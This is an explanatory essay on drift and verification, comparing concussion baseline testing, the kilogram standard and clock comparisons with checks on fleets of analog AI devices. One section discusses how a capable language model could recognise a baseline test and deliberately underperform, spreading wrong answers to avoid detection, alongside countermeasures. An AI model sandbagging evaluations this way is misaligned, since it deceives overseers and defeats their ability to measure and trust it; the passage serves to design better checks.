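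A baseline is a snapshot of an athlete's own earlier scores, while norms come from other people's scores and resemble fleet consensus in machines. Researchers have judged the same concussed athletes against both, which nobody appears to have done with an ageing analog AI model. Most of this research uses ImPACT, a 25-minute test that gives separate scores for verbal memory, visual memory, visual motor speed and reaction time. The body that governs US college sport requires at least one baseline test of some kind, according to *Diagnosis of Sports-Related Concussion Using Symptom Report or Standardized Assessment of Concussion* (2024).

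### The reliable change index

Psychologists often use the reliable change index to decide whether a person's score has really changed. *Assessing individual-level change in dementia research*, a review of such methods, credits the index to Jacobson and colleagues. With a correction for practice, the index is

RCI = (x₂ − x₁ − p) / (SD · √(2(1 − r)))

Here x₁ is the baseline score and x₂ is the later one. The practice effect, p, is the average gain of healthy people who take the test a second time. SD is the standard deviation of scores across people, and r is the test-retest reliability, roughly the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between people. If r were 1, healthy people would keep exactly the same positions relative to one another on a retest, and if it were 0, the first score would not help predict the second.

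The denominator follows from this definition. The rest of the variance, 1 − r, is error, so a single score has an error variance of SD²(1 − r). The difference between two scores includes the error from both, so its error variance is twice as large, and the square root of that is the standard deviation in the denominator.

*Long‐term memory trajectories in seizure‐free patients following epilepsy surgery for hippocampal sclerosis* counts a change as reliable if the index is beyond ±1.645. If the errors are normally distributed, 10% of people who haven't changed fall outside these limits, half of them because their scores dropped. For a test with a standard deviation of 10, the score has to be about 12.7 points below the expected score when r = 0.7, and about 18 points below it when r = 0.4.

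The practice effect can change the result. Suppose r = 0.7 and an athlete's score falls from 88 to 77. The 11-point drop is within the limit. But if healthy athletes gain two points on their second attempt, this athlete is 13 points below the expected score, which is outside the limit.

Some tests are scored without this correction. In the King-Devick test, athletes read rows of numbers aloud as fast as they can, and the usual rule is to take them out of play if they are slower than at baseline. In *Test-Retest Reliability and Interpretation of Common Concussion Assessment Tools*, Broglio, Katz and colleagues (2017) found that uninjured athletes took an average of 43.8 seconds in the first year and 40.9 in the second. An athlete who took 43.8 seconds both times would pass, despite being almost three seconds slower than expected.

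### How much healthy athletes' scores change

Broglio and colleagues tested 4,874 college athletes once a year for two or three years, leaving out anyone who had a concussion between tests. The differences between years show how much scores change without a concussion. The table applies the reliable change formula, including the practice effect, to their ImPACT results after one year. The last column gives the drop that about 5% of the athletes reached or exceeded.

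| ImPACT score | Mean and SD at first test | Reliability r | Drop required by the formula | Drop seen in about 5% of athletes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal memory | 87.9 ± 10.4 | 0.50 | 16.5 | 17 |
| Visual memory | 78.2 ± 13.3 | 0.58 | 18.7 | 18 |
| Visual motor speed | 41.8 ± 6.5 | 0.72 | 7.1 | 6.8 |
| Reaction time (seconds) | 0.587 ± 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.15 slower | 0.12 slower |

The formula works well for the first three scores. For reaction time it requires too large a change, probably because a few very slow results inflate the standard deviation. Broglio and colleagues counted the observed changes because many concussion scores are not normally distributed. A verifier with records from enough unchanged devices could do the same.

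With reliabilities this low, the test will miss many real losses. Suppose a concussion lowers verbal memory scores by 10 points, about one standard deviation. At a 5% false alarm rate, a test with r = 0.50 would detect this loss in only about 25% of injured athletes, compared with about 70% for a test with r = 0.90.

Part of the problem is that brains themselves vary from day to day. Broglio and colleagues point out that poor sleep, anxiety or boredom with repeated testing can change a score as much as a concussion does. They also warn that r can be low because healthy people all score about the same. For example, scores on the Standardized Assessment of Concussion, a five-minute sideline test, bunch near the maximum of 30, and the test's reliability over a year was 0.39.

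Combining several scores catches more injuries but also causes more false alarms. If each of the four ImPACT scores had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, about 19% of healthy athletes would fail at least one. *A review of the validity of computerized neurocognitive assessment tools* lists an experiment by Van Kampen and colleagues in which 93% of 122 concussed athletes scored below their baselines two days after injury, as did 30% of 70 healthy athletes tested after the season.

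How useful such a test is depends on how many of the people who take it are injured. At these error rates, if half of them have a concussion, 76% of those who fail are injured. If a routine check of 1,000 devices had the same error rates and ten devices were faulty, it would flag about nine of the faulty devices and 297 sound ones, so only 3% of the alarms would be correct. Broglio and colleagues suggest treating a drop that few healthy athletes show as a "definite" concussion, but the drop alone cannot justify that certainty. A doctor can also consider the blow to the head and the symptoms, while someone making a routine check of a device may have no other reason to suspect a fault.

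A baseline also becomes less useful as it ages, though slowly in adults. For athletes tested two years apart, reliability was 0.47 for verbal memory, close to the one-year figure, and 0.34 for reaction time. Broglio and colleagues concluded that one baseline on entering college may be enough, but not for adolescents, whose brains are still developing. A new phase-change chip is more like an adolescent because it drifts fastest at first, so a snapshot from the first day soon needs a correction.

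### When norms are as good as a baseline

An athlete's own baseline is a better reference than other people's scores only if the test is reliable enough. If healthy athletes' scores have a standard deviation of SD, the difference between an athlete's score and their own baseline has a standard deviation of SD · √(2(1 − r)), where r is the test's retest reliability, because the baseline contains error too. The two standard deviations are equal when r = 0.5, and the baseline is the noisier reference when r is lower.

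A doctor can do better than either by using both. If M is the population average, the best simple prediction of a healthy athlete's next score, leaving practice aside, is

M + r(x₁ − M)

With M = 88 and r = 0.5, an athlete who scored 98 at baseline should score about 93 next time, since part of the unusually high score was probably luck. This prediction's error has a standard deviation of SD · √(1 − r²), which is never larger than the other two. The table gives all three for a test with SD = 10.

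| Reliability r | Error with own baseline | Error with norms | Error with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 11.0 | 10.0 | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 8.7 |
| 0.7 | 7.7 | 10.0 | 7.1 |
| 0.9 | 4.5 | 10.0 | 4.4 |

The ImPACT reliabilities of 0.47 to 0.72 are in the range where a baseline helps a little or not at all. The largest direct comparison, *Quantifying the Diagnostic Utility of Baseline Testing in Concussion Management* (Pandey, Lahijanian and colleagues, 2025), is consistent with this. It used 1,279 assessments made one or two days after a concussion and 1,551 made at baseline or six months after injury, all from the same group of 1,081 college athletes. The researchers built two statistical models from tests of balance, thinking and symptoms, one using each athlete's change from baseline and the other using the difference from norms.

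The researchers scored each model by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen assessment of a concussed athlete as more likely to show a concussion than a randomly chosen reference assessment. Guessing would score 0.50. The baseline model scored 0.89 and the model with norms scored 0.90. For 86.7% of the athletes, a baseline added no diagnostic benefit. Both models included the athletes' own reports of symptoms, which may account for much of their success, so the result does not show that either reference would work as well with a memory test alone.

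Norms were more likely than baseline scores to correctly identify concussions in Hispanic athletes and in athletes with a history of depression or other psychiatric disorders. The athletes with psychiatric histories may have already had symptoms at baseline, so the injury changed their scores less. Norms might also raise more false alarms for these athletes, since someone with depression can differ from the average without having a concussion. Similarly, an AI device that performed poorly when new may look faulty compared with its siblings even though it matches its own earlier snapshot.

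The opposite error, missing a real decline, affects people who start well above average. An athlete whose verbal memory score falls from 99 to 87 still scores close to the average, even though only about 10% of healthy athletes show a drop that large. Echemendia, Bruce and colleagues studied 223 concussed athletes in *The utility of post-concussion neuropsychological data in identifying cognitive change* and found that doctors could identify most of the meaningful declines without a baseline. Some declines would still be missed without one.

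The wider evidence is less clear than the result of Pandey and colleagues suggests. Hattrup and Gardiner (2020) reviewed five studies of high school, college and professional athletes and found too little evidence to show that baselines improve diagnosis, though this does not rule out a benefit. *Normative Data for Single- and Dual-Task Tandem Gait Performance in Collegiate Athletes* (2025) notes that baselines remain compulsory in US college sport, although norms have performed equally well for several concussion tests and collecting baselines takes a lot of staff time. Pandey and colleagues would use norms for most college athletes who have no baseline and, when money is short, give priority for baseline testing to those likely to benefit.

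### Deliberately low baselines

A baseline is useful only if the athlete was healthy and tried hard when tested. *Brain Vital Signs in Elite Ice Hockey* describes players at baseline as only "theoretically" free of concussion. Athletes studied by Broglio and colleagues reported an average of 0.4 earlier concussions, and any lasting effect of those injuries would have become part of their baseline scores.

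Lack of effort is harder to deal with, because athletes who want to keep playing after a concussion have a reason to score low on purpose before the season. This is called sandbagging. Suppose an athlete who could score 88 for verbal memory scores 72 instead, then scores 70 after a concussion. Comparison with the baseline shows a drop of only two points instead of 18. Comparison with norms would still raise suspicion, because 70 is 1.7 standard deviations below the average. Norms are also much harder to manipulate. Even if one athlete in 20 sandbagged by 15 points when researchers were collecting the norms, the average would fall by only 0.75 points.

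ImPACT has five built-in checks for invalid baselines, listed in *Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder as a Mediating Variable for Invalid Baseline Profiles* (2025). They are mostly limits on how badly a person can plausibly do. For example, a baseline is invalid if the athlete gets less than 69% of the answers right in the learning part of the word memory task. Someone capable of 95% could deliberately score 75% and pass this check.

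Experiments have produced different estimates of how often people can sandbag a baseline test, or deliberately score low on it, without being caught. The Hastings Center describes a 2012 experiment in which Erdal told student athletes to sandbag, and 11% escaped the checks although nobody had taught them how. Schatz and Glatts (2013) cite the same result in *Sandbagging Baseline Test Performance on ImPACT, Without Detection, Is More Difficult* as evidence that the checks work, since they caught the other 89%. But Raab, Peak and Knoderer (2019) found that half escaped in a randomised trial, reported in *Half of Purposeful Baseline Sandbaggers Undetected by ImPACT's Embedded Invalidity Indicators*. According to Butler University, where Peak and Raab did the research, only two of the five checks caught more than 15% of the people trying to cheat.

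These rates come from volunteers following instructions. Athletes with a place on the team at stake might prepare more carefully, or might be too worried about being caught to lower their scores by much. The experiments also do not measure how many athletes sandbag in real life.

Stricter checks would catch more athletes who underperform on purpose, but would also reject more baselines from athletes who tried their best. *Influence of Special Education, ADHD, Autism, and Learning Disorders* reports that 7.1% of 33,772 high school athletes' baselines were invalid by the standard checks. Among athletes with developmental disorders or a history of special education, the figure ranged from 9.7% to 54.3%, depending on the group and the check. Henry Ford Health's *Baseline Concussion Testing Often Reveals Invalid Result* (2018) reports that 56% of athletes aged 10 to 21 failed at least one of four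 checks. These differences suggest that the share of baselines judged invalid depends heavily on which checks are used.

A failed check is poor evidence of cheating. If 20 of 1,000 athletes deliberately scored low, and the checks missed half of them but flagged 7.1% of all athletes, only ten of the 71 flagged athletes would be cheats. The sensible response is to retest the athlete. Broglio and colleagues asked athletes with invalid results on the computerised tests to repeat them, and only 21 had invalid results again. A retest corrects a careless first attempt, but a determined cheat can use it to practise scoring low without failing the checks.

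### A model that recognises its baseline test

An AI device can sandbag a baseline test only if it can recognise the test, choose to give worse answers, and benefit later from being compared with a low score. A simple image classifier on a crossbar can do none of these things. A capable language model might be able to do all three. A baseline test could be easy to recognise because the questions often have known answers and a uniform format, and they arrive before any ordinary user has sent a request.

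The experiments on athletes show why a limit on implausibly bad answers is a weak defence, because a cheat only has to score above it. A model could also get a believable mixture of easy and difficult questions wrong, which would be harder to notice than a general fall in its score. The experiments cannot show how many models would deliberately do badly or how many would escape detection.

If the tendency to sandbag is in the stored weights, a digital twin and any siblings with those weights will probably give the same poor answers. The owner could instead hide the baseline questions among ordinary requests during the first weeks of service, or compare the results with those of a different model known to have similar ability. Conductance readings also help, because the model cannot change them by answering badly unless it is still learning. But they show only whether the hardware has changed,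 not how capable the model was at the start.

A supplier who has promised that a device will stay within 5% of its first score may have a more immediate reason to lower that baseline, because a low score would make the promise easier to keep. They could do this without touching the model, for example by recording the baseline in an unusually warm room. Someone with no stake in the result should therefore record the baseline, or at least choose the questions and the conditions.

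### Choosing between a snapshot and siblings

The rule that a baseline is better than norms only above r = 0.5 applies to chips as well as brains, so a fleet owner can use it to choose a reference. ImPACT's reliabilities can't be assumed for a device, so the owner has to measure the device's reliability by testing unchanged devices more than once.

The Phi-3 siblings that Büchel and colleagues simulated illustrate the choice. The siblings' refusal rates on harmful prompts had a standard deviation of 6.7 percentage points for the unmodified version and 2.5 for the noise-trained one. Suppose these figures include a random error in each device's score with a standard deviation of 2 points (an invented figure, since the simulation held each device's errors fixed). The difference between two scores of the same device would then have a standard deviation of 2√2, or about 2.8 points.

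| Phi-3 fleet | Reliability r | Error with the device's own snapshot | Error with the sibling average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.91 | 2.8 | 6.7 |
| Noise-trained | 0.36 | 2.8 | 2.5 |

For the unmodified fleet, a snapshot is a much better reference than the sibling average. For the noise-trained fleet, the sibling average is slightly better, because noise training has removed most of the lasting differences that a snapshot would record. A verifier can repeat a test on a device many times without the boredom or fatigue that would affect an athlete. If the verifier averaged four independent runs at every check, the random error would fall to 1 point. For the noise-trained fleet, the snapshot's error would fall to 1.4 points and the sibling average's to 1.8, making the snapshot the better reference. Four runs on the same warm afternoon would help less, because the temperature would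 affect them all.

The correction for practice is also useful for devices that cannot learn from a test. In the reliable change formula, p can stand for any change expected in a healthy individual, so the owner can replace the practice effect with the expected effect of ageing. One estimate of that effect is the average change in the siblings' scores since their first checks. If a device's score has fallen by six points and the fleet's average has fallen by five, the device is only one point below its expected score.

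This removes false alarms caused by normal ageing, but it requires more trust than the same correction in sport. Researchers estimate an athlete's practice effect from people who have not had a concussion, but every sibling device has been ageing too, so the formula counts a loss shared by the whole fleet as normal. The owner therefore needs a separate limit on p itself, based on how much loss is acceptable, not how much is typical.

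## The kilogram: what comparisons reveal when every standard may change

A limit on the loss shared by a whole fleet is useful only if the owner can measure that loss. The scientists who maintain the world's mass standards had this problem for over a century. From 1889 to 2019 a single metal cylinder defined the kilogram, and for most of that time scientists could check it only against other cylinders.

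### A standard that could not be wrong

The cylinder, known as the international prototype, is about 39 mm in height and diameter and is made of 90% platinum and 10% iridium. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) keeps it near Paris in a vault that opens only with three keys from three different holders. While it defined the unit, it was a golden reference, correct by definition. If someone had scraped 50 micrograms (µg) off it, its mass would still have been exactly 1 kg, and every other kilogram weight would officially have become 50 µg heavier.

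According to *The SI unit of mass* (Davis, 2003), the international prototype kilogram was chosen because its mass matched that of the previous standard, a platinum cylinder from the end of the 18th century. By 1939 the older cylinder appeared to have lost 430 µg in 58 years relative to the new one. Other platinum cylinders of similar manufacture had lost mass at similar rates, so the older standard had probably changed rather than the new one.

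The BIPM stored official copies beside the prototype and sent about 30 others to member countries. For the first check of these national copies, from 1899 to 1911, it left the prototype in the vault and used the average of a group of copies that agreed with one another. Almost all the copies seemed stable, and the physicist Guillaume predicted that the kilogram would stay constant to within 10 µg for 10,000 years. But the check was a form of fleet consensus, so it could show only that the copies had stayed close to each other.

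Later comparisons included the prototype and gave a different picture. By the third check, from 1988 to 1992, most of the official copies appeared to have gained about 50 µg on the prototype over a century. Of 27 other copies, 22 also seemed heavier than at their first calibration. A balance shows only the difference between two masses, so all these histories would have produced the same reading:

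| Possible history | Change in the prototype | Change in a copy | Change in the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the prototype lost mass | −50 µg | 0 | 50 µg |
| Only the copy gained mass | 0 | +50 µg | 50 µg |
| Both gained mass, perhaps from dirt | +30 µg | +80 µg | 50 µg |
| Both lost mass, perhaps from wear | −70 µg | −20 µg | 50 µg |

A single cause could have changed dozens of copies, because they were made of the same alloy and went through similar cleaning. A change in the prototype alone was therefore not necessarily the simpler explanation. The prototype also had an unusual history, since the BIPM had first stored it under a partial vacuum. Davis knew of no plausible mechanism for either a steady gain by the copies or a loss by the prototype, and he could not rule out that all the cylinders were drifting together.

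### The prototype leaves the vault

In 2014 the BIPM took out the prototype and its six official copies for the first time since the third check. Repeated weighings of the same cylinders had a standard deviation of 0.4 µg, so the balance could easily detect a change of 50 µg. Cleaning and steam washing removed 16.8 µg from the prototype and an average of 15 µg from all seven cylinders. Because these amounts are much larger than the weighing error, the official definition had come to mean the mass of the prototype just after cleaning.

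After cleaning, the copies had changed by an average of only 1 µg relative to the prototype since the third check, with a standard deviation of 3 µg. If the earlier trend had continued, they would have gained about 10 µg. *Calibration campaign in anticipation of the kg redefinition* (Stock, 2015) reports that another copy, kept at the French Academy of Sciences during those years, had also changed by only 1 µg.

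The earlier trend therefore remains unexplained. Dirt may account for part of it, because nobody measured how much mass the 1946 cleaning removed. The new result also does not show that the prototype was stable after 1992, because the differences between the cylinders would have been the same if each had lost 30 µg.

### How an error of 35 micrograms went unnoticed

While the prototype was in the vault, the BIPM calibrated other countries' standards with ten working standards made of the same alloy. The 2014 campaign showed that all ten had lost mass relative to the prototype, by between 18 and 88 µg. As a result, the BIPM had been reporting masses up to 35 µg too high. Stock explains that BIPM staff had noticed the working standards drifting apart, but without the prototype could not detect the drift they shared.

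The way the staff interpreted the weighings helped to hide it. According to CCM's *Report of the 15th meeting* (2015), the minutes of the international committee on mass measurement, comparisons within the set gave only the differences in mass between standards. To turn these into masses, the staff had to assume that one or two of the standards had stayed constant, and they chose the assumption that made the whole set look most stable.

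For example, suppose three standards lose 20, 30 and 40 µg. Weighing them against each other shows only that their masses have moved apart in steps of 10 µg. If the staff assume that the middle one is constant, the other two seem to have changed by +10 and −10 µg. This assumption makes the set look as stable as possible, but it hides the average loss of 30 µg.

The official uncertainty was 7 µg, a fifth of the actual error. The committee credited the metrologist Lars Nielsen with first noticing that something might be wrong. Each standard's loss was roughly proportional to the number of times the BIPM had weighed it, which suggested wear. In the statistical model the BIPM adopted, the wear began in 2004, the year the BIPM modified one of its balances. CCM (2015) noted that the BIPM would update certificates issued from 2003 to 2013. National institutes' own uncertainties for 1 kg calibrations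 ranged from 28 to 1,850 µg, so the error made little difference to most users.

The correction depended on the choice of model. The BIPM gave the corrected masses an uncertainty of 3 µg, but the model's uncertainty would have been 17 µg if the BIPM had included the disagreement between the models it tried. Anyone who uses a model of ageing to correct an old record of an analog chip has to make a similar choice.

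To catch such wear earlier, the BIPM now uses some of its standards much more often than others. Stock and Davidson (2026), in *Report on the Calculation of the CCM Consensus Value for the Kilogram*, describe three groups: six standards used for everyday work, three used once a year to check those six, and three used only once every five years. If weighing wears the standards down, the ones used more often will lose mass relative to the others. Stock (2017), in *Report from the BIPM mass laboratories*, reports an early result, a correction of 2.5 µg after one such comparison.

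The owner of a fleet of AI devices could likewise keep a few switched off and test them once a year. This would reveal wear caused by use, but not changes that happen with time alone, such as the glass settling in a phase-change cell, because the spare devices would drift too.

### Why more siblings do not help

The same limit applies to any group of objects that people can compare only with each other. Let x_i(t) be the value of object i at time t. It consists of a starting value, a change c(t) that every object shares, and a change d_i(t) of its own:

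x_i(t) = x_i(0) + c(t) + d_i(t)

The difference between any two objects is then

x_i(t) − x_j(t) = [x_i(0) − x_j(0)] + [d_i(t) − d_j(t)]

A change shared by all the devices cancels in the difference between any two of them, so no calculation that uses only these differences can recover it. A thousand devices allow 499,500 pairwise comparisons, but only 999 of these are independent, and there are 1,000 unknown values. Adding more devices does not help, because each new device adds one unknown value and only one independent comparison.

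The BIPM ran into this limit in 2014, when the 840 equations from its weighings had no unique solution until staff added the condition that the clean prototype was exactly 1 kg. For the same reason, analysts needed measurements from ships to correct the batch of Argo floats whose salinity readings drifted too high.

Even the individual changes are not fully determined. Adding 5 to c(t) and subtracting 5 from every d_i(t) leaves all the values unchanged. Saying that one device has drifted by 5 units therefore means only that it has drifted by 5 units relative to the others, unless someone has measured c(t) separately.

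AI devices have an advantage over metal cylinders here, because a verifier can record their outputs as numbers. Comparing a device with its own baseline snapshot gives

x_i(t) − x_i(0) = c(t) + d_i(t)

which still includes the shared change. The prototype could have no useful snapshot while it defined the unit, because every record of its mass would have read 1 kg. A snapshot can still mislead if the test equipment has changed, as with phase-change chips, or if someone has altered the record.

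### Three clocks and a hidden correlation

Comparisons can still provide information about how each object changes. For example, people can measure an atomic clock's stability only by comparing it with other clocks, as *The correlation of co-located hydrogen masers* (2017) explains. In 1974 Gray and Allan introduced the three-cornered hat, a method that estimates how much each of three clocks fluctuates. Lau, Pollarolo and Mena-Parra still use it in *SimpleClock* (2026) to test inexpensive clocks for astronomy.

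Let σ_A², σ_B² and σ_C² be the variances of the three clocks' fluctuations, and let s_AB² be the variance of the difference between clocks A and B. If the clocks fluctuate independently, their variances add:

s_AB² = σ_A² + σ_B²

s_AC² = σ_A² + σ_C²

s_BC² = σ_B² + σ_C²

Adding the first two equations and subtracting the third leaves 2σ_A², so

σ_A² = (s_AB² + s_AC² − s_BC²)/2

and similar formulas give the other two. Suppose the true variances are 1, 4 and 9. The differences then have variances of 5, 10 and 13, and the formula gives (5 + 10 − 13)/2 = 1 for clock A, which is right.

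Now suppose B and C stand in the same room and respond to its temperature, so that their fluctuations have a covariance of 2. Covariance measures how much two quantities vary together. The variance of the difference between B and C falls by twice the covariance, from 13 to 9, while the other two variances stay the same.

| Clock | True variance | Estimate if all three are independent | Estimate if B and C have a covariance of 2 |
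|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 9 | 9 | 7 |

Clock A is the most stable of the three, but it now looks less stable than B because the formula has added the covariance to A's variance and subtracted it from the other two. If every pair of clocks had the same covariance, the formula would have subtracted it from all three estimates and made every clock look more stable than it was.

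A larger covariance can make the error obvious. With a covariance of 5, the estimate for B would be −1, which is impossible for a variance. In *Characterization of Frequency Standard Instability by Estimation of Their Covariance Matrix*, Tavella and Premoli found negative estimates like this in a year of data from three caesium clocks in Turin. None of the variance estimates was negative for averaging times of up to 10 days, but one was at 30 days and longer. Slow changes in the clocks' surroundings are a likely cause.

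If the clocks may be correlated, there are three equations for six unknowns (three variances and three covariances). Tavella and Premoli choose the solution with the least overall correlation mathematically possible. This removes the negative variances but does not measure the correlation. In the table's example, all the estimates are positive, so their method would treat the clocks as independent and give the same wrong answers.

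*The correlation of co-located hydrogen masers* describes how to use two more clocks, D and E in this example, to estimate the covariance of the suspect pair, B and C. The three-cornered hat gives a variance of 4 for B when applied to B, D and E, and 9 for C when applied to C, D and E. The variance of the difference between B and C would be 13 if they were independent, but it is 9, so their covariance is (4 + 9 − 9)/2 = 2. This works only if D and E are independent of each other and of B and C, which nobody can confirm from the same five clocks.

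Making clocks more independent can also make them noisier. The three clocks that Lau and colleagues tested get their time from navigation satellites, so an error in one satellite's signal can affect them all. The researchers therefore made two of the clocks ignore some satellites, so that the two had fewer than about half of their satellites in common. In one mode, this left each with about eight satellites instead of 12 to 15, and the clocks became less stable. The change could have exposed shared errors, but using fewer satellites also added noise, and the test could not separate the two effects.

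A verifier could use the three-cornered hat method for AI devices when the test equipment varies from one check to the next. The equipment's error is the same for all three devices, so it cancels when they are compared, and the formula estimates how much each device varies on its own. But if two of the devices share a rack that warms up in the afternoon, the third will look less steady than it is.

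### A constant in place of a cylinder

On 20 May 2019 the kilogram stopped depending on any object. Its definition now fixes the value of the Planck constant, which relates the energy of light to its frequency. Stock, Davidson and Fang (2022), in *Dissemination of the Kilogram Following Its Redefinition*, point out that any national measurement institute can now, in principle, produce its own kilogram.

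Two main methods can measure mass without the prototype, so either can reveal a change that all the metal cylinders share. A Kibble balance holds an object up with an electromagnetic force, and electrical measurements relate that force to the Planck constant. The other method calculates the number of atoms in a nearly perfect silicon sphere from its volume and the spacing between the atoms.

Since the redefinition, the prototype's mass can differ from 1 kg. According to CCM's *Calculation of the Consensus Value for the Kilogram 2026* (2026), its mass is now 1 kg − 12 µg, with a standard uncertainty of 20 µg, so it may still be exactly 1 kg. The measurement also cannot show which cylinder changed before 1992, because nobody could measure the Planck constant accurately enough at the time.

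The constant does not change, but the experiments that measure it disagree. In 2017 some results were as much as four standard uncertainties apart. BIPM (2025) explains that countries therefore use an average of their results, called the consensus value, until the experiments agree well enough. Stock and Davidson list the results for each institute. In the 2021 comparison, Canada's Kibble balance and Germany's silicon spheres differed by 50 µg, or about 2.8 times their combined uncertainty. By 2024 the difference had fallen to 28 µg, about 1.5 times the combined uncertainty.

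This average is also a fleet consensus, but its members work on different physical principles. A fault in the theory of the Kibble balance would probably not affect the silicon spheres in the same way, so the two methods would disagree and expose the fault. The ten cylinders were all made of the same alloy, so comparing them gave no such protection.

The institutes also limit how fast the official value can change. The average of the last three comparisons was 15 µg below the old kilogram. The previous consensus value was 7 µg below it, and the rules allow a review to limit each change to 5 µg, so the new value is 12 µg below. This keeps calibrations steady from year to year, but if the new average is right, the official value takes longer to reach it.

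### What could anchor an AI model

For an AI model, an equivalent standard would define correct behaviour without relying on any device or on a record of a device's past behaviour. Tasks with provable answers come closest. The product of 17 and 23 is 391 regardless of the state of the hardware, and a simple program can check proposed solutions to many harder problems. If all 20 devices in a fleet fall from 96% to 88% on such tasks, their scores still match each other, but checking their answers shows that they have all become less accurate.

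These tasks also need no stored answers, because a program can generate new problems and calculate their answers at each check. An adversary therefore has no answer file to alter, and a device cannot pass by memorising old questions. The owner should keep the program fixed so that the difficulty stays the same, since harder problems would make an unchanged device look worse.

A written specification of behaviour can cover things that mathematics cannot, such as refusing to help make a nerve agent. The text will not drift, and a hash can show that nobody has edited it. But the result of testing a model against it still depends on the judge, as in the refusal tests. A measured kilogram similarly depends on the Kibble balance, even though the Planck constant is fixed. Using several different kinds of judge would be safer than using several copies of one.

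Neither anchor covers all of a model's behaviour. The kilogram had one unknown shared change, so one constant was enough to determine it. For an AI model tested on 1,000 probes, the shared change c(t) is a list of 1,000 changes, one for each probe. If 200 of the probes have provable answers, the verifier can check whether the fleet still gets those right, but has no anchor for the other 800.

The 200 results might give some warning about the remaining probes, because drift often affects many outputs together. But the warning is unreliable, because abilities can also change separately, as mathematics and refusals did in the simulated Llama devices. A specification would cover some of the remaining probes, but it would usually allow many answers to an open question. A fleet could therefore become vaguer or change its advice and still meet the specification.

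The kilogram's history also suggests when to introduce an anchor. The BIPM brought out the prototype in 2014 so that laboratories could measure the Planck constant in terms of the old kilogram before giving it up. The new unit therefore matched the old one to within a small uncertainty. The owner of an AI device should similarly run the provable tasks and apply the specification while the device is new and its makers still have good reason to trust it. This matters most for a device that learned in place, because it has no stored weights that the owner could later use to check how well it first performed.
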